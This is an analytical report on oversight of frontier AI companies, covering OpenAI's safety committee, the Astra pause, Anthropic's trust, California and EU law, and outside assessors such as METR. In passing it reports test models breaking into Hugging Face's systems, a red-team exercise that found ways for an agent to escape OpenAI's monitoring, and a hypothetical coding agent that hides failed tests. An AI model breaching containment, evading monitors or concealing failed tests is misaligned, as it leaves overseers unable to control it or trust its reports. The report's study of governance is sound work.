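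Rosie Campbell, a former employee, told the jury that OpenAI had become more focused on products over the years. She had worked on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI. OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024, along with its Superalignment team, which had worked on keeping future AI under human control. The company offered people other jobs, but Campbell left because she saw none in which she could continue her work. Her testimony and Kolter's can both be true, since a company can employ many people to make the next model safe and still do less research on more distant dangers.

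On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had neglected safety or whether Altman had misled Murati. Musk said he would appeal.

### The Hugging Face incident and the preparedness team

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The power to halt a release was of little use because the models were still in internal testing. Staff had to decide how closely to supervise the tests and when to resume them after a problem. The agreements give the committee oversight of development as well as deployment, so it could have reviewed those decisions.

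It is not publicly known whether it did. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the company's investigation, but it has not said what the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain the models. TechCrunch asked OpenAI for Kolter's view of its approach to safety after the incident and got no reply, according to a report that Dmytro Syzov (2026) republished in Ukrainian. Kolter had not commented publicly by then.

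*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. If managers don't know how capable a model is, the directors they brief are unlikely to know either.

In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

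Despite their disagreement, both sides describe an arrangement in which different senior staff are responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI added that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Specialists may well understand each danger better than a central team would. The arrangement is riskier for a model that causes moderate concern in several areas at once, because someone has to combine the results. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could do that, but there is little evidence so far of how well it works.

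### The August pause

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

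Eleven days later the company disclosed a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

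OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed the incident and Astra as the two developments behind the changes. The company also tightened the monitoring of its training runs, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Because these steps took substantial resources, they are better evidence of restraint than a promise to be careful.

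It is less clear whether they satisfied OpenAI's own rules. If a model reaches Critical for cyberattacks, the Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted some of the work on Astra and let the rest continue under the new controls. Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising, since it had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level. The new controls could be considered the missing standard, but that argument is less convincing because OpenAI hadn't written them before it needed them.

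OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, but it judged the safeguards good enough for release and released the model within days. In tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other defences had to catch the rest, about one request in twelve.

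OpenAI's three announcements did not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have reviewed every step, and Astra's release should have needed its review, but the public record of the pause shows only decisions by the company.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. While at OpenAI, he helped develop a widely used method of training language models from human feedback. He left in 2021 to study whether AI systems might threaten the people who make them. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned of a meaningful risk that people could irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI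 doomer to its board of directors* (2026) linked the appointment to the scrutiny that followed the July incident.

Christiano can read a technical safety report and notice what is missing, which matters a great deal on a committee that gets its information from management. He will also be hard to portray as a company loyalist. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment is promising but is not yet evidence about releases.

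### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

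News outlets described the decision differently. Beaumont called it a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also said the company had chosen not to release it. The difference matters less than it seems to for judging whether OpenAI's safety rules work, since either way the company kept a finished or nearly finished model from customers because of how it behaved.

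The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, so it was also convenient publicity. But The Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the timing.

Who made the decision is still uncertain. Jain gave the public explanation, and under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leadership would make the final decision, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The committee could have asked for the delay privately, as it had with earlier models, but there is no public evidence that it did. If management acted alone, the delay is still good news, but the committee didn't use its veto.

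### Staff, overlapping boards and the missing report

Not For Private Gain's most practical complaint is about staff. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the corporation. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money and run its general operations, but it had no chief executive.

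Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave OpenAI's side at the trial. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation does OpenAI's AI research and "ensures safety". On this view, the committee doesn't need its own researchers because it can question the company's 200 or so safety staff.

This division of labour is reasonable until the committee doubts what those people tell it, since they work for the corporation whose releases it reviews. Two or three employees who answered only to the committee could read the test logs, compare them with management's summary and tell the directors what to ask about. This would cost almost nothing for an organisation with a stake worth nearly $200 billion. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, of the nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.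 Ten months later he and four others signed the Not For Private Gain report. Calvin was hardly neutral, since OpenAI had sent him a subpoena while defending itself against Musk, but the company could answer this criticism by publishing how many staff the committee has.

The group also complains that the two boards had almost the same members. In early September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. If they halted a release on behalf of the nonprofit, the same people would therefore have to deal with the lost revenue at the corporation. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website.

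The agreements partly address this problem. On safety, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, so directors who sit on both boards should not face conflicting duties. They must also take annual training in both sets of duties. Altman is the only director who works for the company. Directors would still find it hard to vote against a launch they had spent months planning as members of the other board.

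OpenAI also had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano fills that seat if he stays off the corporation's board, and his statement mentions only the nonprofit board.

The agreements require the company to report publicly, at least once a year, on progress towards its mission. It had not published a report by early September 2026, and the first anniversary of the restructuring was due in late October. Not For Private Gain asked the company to include when and how the committee had used its authority, what resources the committee had, and what the committee had heard about the Hugging Face incident. Because the required subject is progress towards the mission, OpenAI could publish a report that is mostly about its charitable grants and says little about the committee.

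### What the two delays prove

Kolter testified that the committee reviewed models, asked for two of them to be delayed, and met no resistance. This is good evidence that the committee oversees releases in practice. The Deployment Safety Board, by contrast, could not count on seeing a model before users did. Few bodies with formal power to stop a release have a chair who has testified under oath to using it.

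The lack of resistance is harder to interpret. It could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee asked for little. Managers would accept a week's delay to finish paperwork more easily than a two-month delay while a rival prepared its own launch, and Kolter did not say which kind of delay the committee had requested. Axon's drones and OpenAI's adult mode suggest that stopping a release is hardest once the chief executive has publicly committed to it. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee has ever faced that situation.

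Kolter's committee had existed in its independent form for about 20 months when he testified, but the agreements with the attorneys general were not in force for the first 13. If both requests came before October 2025, they are evidence that the committee's older, weaker power could work, but not that the agreements changed anything.

The delays also don't prove that anyone became safer. The committee might have been wrong to worry, or management might have fixed the problem anyway. Finding out would require the name of each model, its planned and actual release dates, what the committee asked for, and what changed before launch. The most useful detail would be a safeguard that reached customers and was not in management's original plan. If OpenAI has since released both models, it could probably publish most of this without helping an attacker.

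## Can legal independence, law or outside inspection make a board effective?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets most of its information from the managers whose releases it may have to stop. A separate legal structure could protect such a committee from management, a law could penalise a company for breaking its own safety rules, and outside inspectors could check what managers tell the directors. Each of these measures now applies to at least one large company, but companies can withdraw or weaken much of what they have agreed to.

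### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta can't take back money already in the trust that pays for its Oversight Board, but it decides whether to add more.

The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless following them would break the law. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the board found that a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI, contained hate speech against refugees, and it overturned Meta's decision to leave the video on Facebook. However, the board had no power over the software used to make it.

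The board's policy recommendations are only advisory. Meta has promised to answer them publicly, usually within 60 days, but it may reject them. When the board turned five in late 2025, it had made more than 300 recommendations, and by the board's own count Meta had adopted or was working on about three quarters of them. No other advisory body described so far has published a comparable record. But a clearer notice to users counts as much in that total as a change that costs Meta money.

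The remaining quarter can matter a lot, as in the case of deepfakes. Bell (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* that in September 2026 the board called those rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritise AI content that users report. Meta can also change its policies without asking the board. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, and the board later complained that Meta had acted hastily.

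The board has no say in releases, but it can study AI products. In July 2026 it published useful tests of ten AI models from six providers, though no company has to act on the results. EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026) reports that, on average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries that protect it better.

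A similar board could review launches if its contract gave it the right to see products beforehand. It would have to work faster than the Oversight Board, which can take up to 90 days on an ordinary case.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has power over who sits on the company's board, not over its products. The trust holds a special class of share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the company's October 2026 application to sell shares to the public. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company and to know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

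A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders. Even someone who bought every ordinary share on the market couldn't outvote them. The founders lose this power if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

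The founders' share does not let them choose the trust's directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public in early October, so it is hard to judge how easily they could overrule it.

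The trust's appointees also did not hold a majority on the board of directors. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. If they split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote. The trust could solve this by filling the vacancy.

Electing directors does not give Anthropic's trustees a veto over the release of a model they consider too dangerous. To stop the release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the directors would then have to instruct the executives. If the trustees learned of the problem a week before the launch, they would probably be too late. Their power is better suited to correcting a slow decline in the company's standards, which they could notice in time to act.

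Anthropic made a change of that kind in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In its original frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, it had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

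The trust did not prevent the change, and there is no public sign that it tried. The trustees may have found Kaplan's argument convincing, or they may have objected privately and lost. A published opinion from the trustees would have shown which happened without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

### Do unusual company structures change conduct?

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the legal structures and conduct of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and asks what could enforce each company's stated mission. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of large technology companies, published the comparison in November 2026. Google is a useful comparison because its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. If the special structures at OpenAI and Anthropic worked, those companies should behave differently from Google when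 their missions conflict with profit.

Lévesque found that they did not, because all three companies need enormous sums to train and run their models and in the end "move to the beat of the market". In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the report, Lévesque (2026) added that the prospect of selling shares to the public increases this pressure.

Three companies are too few to separate the effect of legal structure from everything else that differs between them. OpenAI's decisions to pause training in August 2026 and to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also fit the conclusion badly, though there is no public evidence that the nonprofit's directors made either one.

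Defenders can answer that a public benefit corporation promises less than its critics suppose. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose, so a decision that favours investors is not necessarily a breach. The structure gives directors legal protection if they turn down a profitable launch, and the trust, rather than the shareholders, chooses most of them. Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic was playing down the dangers of AI in its filing, still described the trust as a good governance body, though not an AI safety body.

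Those protections help directors who want to be careful, but they do little to compel reluctant ones. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for failing to strike the balance. A patient harmed by a product would have to rely on other law. OpenAI has at least made its commitments to two state attorneys general, who can enforce them.

### What California, the European Union and New York require

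California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, how it considers them when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The law does not require an ethics or safety board.

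The company must follow what it publishes, so breaking a published promise can violate the law. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Lévesque cites an updated filing in which Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 12 minutes. The fine would matter less than the lawsuit, which could expose internal documents and embarrass the directors.

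SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a company can face a penalty for ignoring a precise rule for stopping development only if it has published that rule. OpenAI's newer rules fit this incentive, since they omit its older promise to stop developing a model at the Critical level. The law lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, and nothing in the law forbade it.

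The European Union's AI Act carries much larger fines. For a provider of general-purpose AI models, the maximum is 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On revenue of $33.2 billion, 3% would be about $1 billion. The Act as passed let the European Commission start fining these providers in August 2026.

Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. For the most capable models, the Code requires a company to make particular people responsible for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is effective. A committee of directors could oversee risk and an internal audit team could do the checking, which is close to the three lines of defence that Schuett recommends. The company must also give these people enough money, staff and access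 to information, which many internal boards lack.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. Under the Code, outside evaluators should test the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

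New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The agreed version will require developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies. The law takes effect in January 2027, so enforcement has not yet affected any release.

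### Protection for staff who report a problem

These laws could help a board by protecting people who bring it information. SB 53 forbids a company to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors about reports at least every quarter. Directors therefore get information that doesn't depend on the launch manager's summary.

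But SB 53 defines these employees narrowly, as people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks should qualify. An engineer on the clinic assistant probably would not, and a missed symptom in one patient's message falls far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California's general whistleblower law covers the engineer if she reports a breach of the law, but the product she reports could be dangerous without breaking any law.

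The EU Code commits companies not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks from the most capable models, and to remind staff of this protection every year. The engineer would have the same difficulty under the Code, because a badly written summary of patients' messages is a risk from one product.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has recently examined Anthropic's safety claims at two levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the review with less access, came out on 20 October 2026. It assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report; METR's staff later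 received wider access.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also saw examples missing from the public version that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, this conclusion will be less reassuring as they become more capable.

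Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication but did neither, which speaks well of the company because the review was hardly flattering. A veto still matters when it goes unused, because reviewers may soften their wording to avoid a fight. Readers will also never hear of a review that a company suppresses.

Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced a more ambitious arrangement that gave METR staff "employee-like access". The company had also pledged, in a voluntary accord at the White House, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received desks, equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions but gave up its veto over the findings, according to Boero's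 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented the first results in November, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The question matters because AI that builds better AI could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can test them. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

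In its public risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the version METR read, Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference in confidence matters even though 1.97 is trivially different from 2, and readers learned of it only because an outsider had read both versions.

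METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The reviewers published everything they saw in October, but they saw little. When they saw much more in November, readers had to take most of the important evidence on trust. A company's directors are the obvious people to read the evidence that the public can't, since they can keep it confidential and act on it.

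Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No." Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and was too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

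METR's later reviews weaken the concern that it is too close to Anthropic. Its staff criticised Anthropic's methods and questioned how the company had described its own progress, which friends of the company might have avoided. The reviews don't answer the objection that METR lacks authority, because it can publish its concerns about a model but can't delay the model's release.

### The assessors at OpenAI

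On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI too. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing or use by OpenAI's staff, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's tests detect faults such as deception.

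Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is a weaker check on what the company tells its directors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, records of past tests, and OpenAI's written arguments that its systems are safe. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although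 OpenAI covers its computing costs.

Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee directly. Directors who have relied on management's account will now get a report from outside the company. Giving the committee the complete findings may be the most useful term in the agreement, because the committee, unlike Transluce, can halt a release.

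Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees. She said staff interviews "help you find your blind spots" in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

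Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer with a worrying test result may therefore decide to say nothing. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

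OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but when the finding is that managers ignored a warning, it mostly gives the company time to prepare an answer.

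Even with these limits, the pilot gives assessors much more time than before. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists earlier examples, including eight days for an outside test of GPT-5.5 and less than a week for tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those assessors had to work quickly because a release date was approaching. Apollo's four months aren't tied to a release date, so its staff can follow up a strange result, but a model may reach the public long before their report does.

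An earlier exercise suggests that such visits can have practical results. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for ways that an AI agent could escape OpenAI's monitoring, and found several. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The exercise was only part of the reason for this change, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident that summer.

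### Internal deployment and the power to withdraw

Some of these arrangements also cover AI that a company uses only internally. The table compares them by whether they do and by what the company can take back.

| Support | Reaches internal deployment? | What the company can withdraw or weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | No | Future funding, and the policies that the board applies |
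| Anthropic's trust | Only through the directors it elects | The trust's powers, if founders and employees agree, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risks | The promises in its framework, but not the duty to have one |
| EU AI Act and Code | Partly, mainly for models the company intends to sell in the EU | Its signature on the Code, but not its duties under the Act |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | The access |
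| OpenAI's assessors | Yes, with limits on what they publish | The access, once the agreed pilots end |

Of these three approaches, outside inspection has reached furthest into the companies. From February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of the AI agents their own staff use, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies have also begun to describe their own procedures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on the review a model goes through before internal deployment. But all four companies joined METR's pilot voluntarily and could decline the next one.

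SB 53 is harder to avoid. A large developer must assess catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and regularly send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office still depends on the company to discover any problem and describe it honestly. A legislature could combine the strengths of both by requiring companies to admit inspectors, protecting employees who speak to them, and requiring that the full findings go to directors who can stop a model.

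Suppose a coding agent inside OpenAI has learned to hide failed tests from the engineers who use it. Apollo's team might find this in the agent's records, and the committee could then ask for changes. If the engineers who use the clinic assistant's software discovered that its summaries were dropping chest pain, they could not use this process, because the assessors look for models that deceive people or escape control, and California's reporting duties begin with catastrophes. The patient would still depend on the launch review, ordinary health and consumer law, and a nurse who reads the whole message.

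## What do studies across many organisations show?

A study of many organisations could show whether boards typically improve products or miss problems. Individual examples can't settle this, because companies can pick the successes and critics the failures. The researchers would need to know how many launches each board saw, how many it changed, delayed or refused, and how often management overruled it. They would also need a good estimate of what would have happened to the same products without a board.

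Suppose a board asks for changes to 40 launches in a year. If the product teams had already planned to make the changes to 15 of them, the board deserves credit for only 25. A company could find this out by having each team file its release plan before the review and comparing the plan with what customers received. The comparison would still miss some of the board's effect, because teams may plan more carefully when they expect a review.

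Showing that a board reduces harm is much harder. Suppose 2% of products cause a serious incident without a board and 1% do with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to randomly assign about 2,300 products to each group. Even at Microsoft, which completed nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI in a year, the experiment would take almost two years, and the company would have to release half of the products without a review.

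The existing studies measure easier things, such as whether a company has a board and whether its staff think the board is useful.

### How common are AI councils?

The best recent figures come from the Conference Board, a business membership organisation. Its *From Principles to Practice*, published in April 2026, draws on a survey of 130 leaders in corporate governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship. Morrison (2026) reports in *AI Governance* that 52% said their company had a central AI council, steering committee or equivalent. Another 36% said their company coordinated its AI work in a more scattered way, and 12% said it had no formal coordination.

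If the 130 companies were a random sample of large companies, the true share with a council could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower. More importantly, a council may choose software suppliers and organise training without ever reviewing a launch. About 63% of the companies had AI principles or a framework for the whole business, but only 44% reported applying them to system design.

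Only 23% of respondents rated their board of directors as highly AI literate, and these boards were adding people with general technology expertise much more often than AI specialists (51% against 3%). AI literacy matters for any ethics board that reports to the directors, who have to understand a worrying test result before they can act on it.

Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, concludes that governance helps companies adopt AI faster. It surveyed 950 senior business leaders for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) and judged that 11% of boards of directors provided strong AI oversight. The firm's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits* (2026) reports that organisations with such boards were twice as likely as the whole sample to have fully integrated AI. But the cause could run the other way, because a company that already uses AI everywhere has more reason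 to oversee it. Adoption is also a poor measure of safety, because a company could fully integrate AI by putting a faulty assistant in every clinic.

### What do ratings of AI companies measure?

The Future of Life Institute rates AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, its staff collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The table gives the grades for the two areas closest to the work of a safety board.

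| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

One of the governance grade's four indicators covers the company's legal structure and mandate, and the other three cover whistleblowing. A company could therefore set up an excellent board to review product launches and barely improve its grade. Microsoft, which publishes more about its reviews than most companies, is not among the nine companies graded.

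The panel's comments on safety frameworks are more useful. The experts noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, that Meta's framework gives directors no power over deployment, and that xAI has no defined decision-maker or oversight body. These are weaknesses in the companies' rules, but the grades can't show how often anyone has exploited them, because the institute relies on public information and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

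In a few cases, the panel could compare a company's rules with its conduct. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what someone may say about the company.

The institute campaigns for stronger AI safety, so its choice of judges matters. It says it selected people without conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded the nonprofit Encode. Nathan Calvin, also of Encode, signed the Not For Private Gain report criticising OpenAI. Revanur's views may not have affected OpenAI's grade, but readers can't check because the institute publishes only the average of the judges' grades. The grades are also slightly dated, because the institute stopped collecting evidence before OpenAI's pause in August and the arrival of outside assessors.

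SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates only the companies' published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applied 65 criteria to 12 of them, covering how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for doing so. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on an earlier round of ratings. On SaferAI's scale, 0% means a framework does not mention a principle, and 100% means exemplary implementation. Anthropic scored highest in that earlier round with 35%, OpenAI got 33% and Google DeepMind got 20%. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said Google had done some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

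Neither a low score nor a high one proves how carefully a company behaves. Campos's explanation shows why for low scores, and a company with a high score can later withdraw the commitments that earned it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, so agreement between the two ratings is weaker confirmation than it appears.

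### What do people who work with review boards think?

Hadley and colleagues approached 35 people about algorithm review boards and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023. They chose people with hands-on experience over executives, who might know the company's policy but not what happened in practice. Eight interviewees worked at organisations that had a board, including all those from health and finance. Of the other nine, seven thought a board would be promising for their organisation, and one disagreed because the organisation was too small.

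When asked what makes internal oversight work, ten of the 17 mentioned connecting it with existing bodies or methods, such as a bank's risk management or a hospital's compliance procedures. Six mentioned support from leaders, which three considered the most important factor. One said, roughly, that people care if their boss does.

The greatest obstacle was the tension between responsible AI and profit, which thirteen interviewees described. Seven said colleagues saw oversight as a burden because it slowed development. Six thought it was hard to hold anyone responsible, especially where the board had no power to stop a project. These counts are a rough guide to importance because they reflect what came to mind in an interview. An interviewee who didn't mention leadership, for example, may have taken it for granted.

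Review times varied widely. At one financial organisation, approval was almost instant for a low-risk model and took between two weeks and a month for a complex one. At one health organisation, a tool that worked with electronic health records could need more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. A technology company that releases a new model every few months would find the health organisation's timetable very difficult to follow, even if the clinic assistant warranted such a long review.

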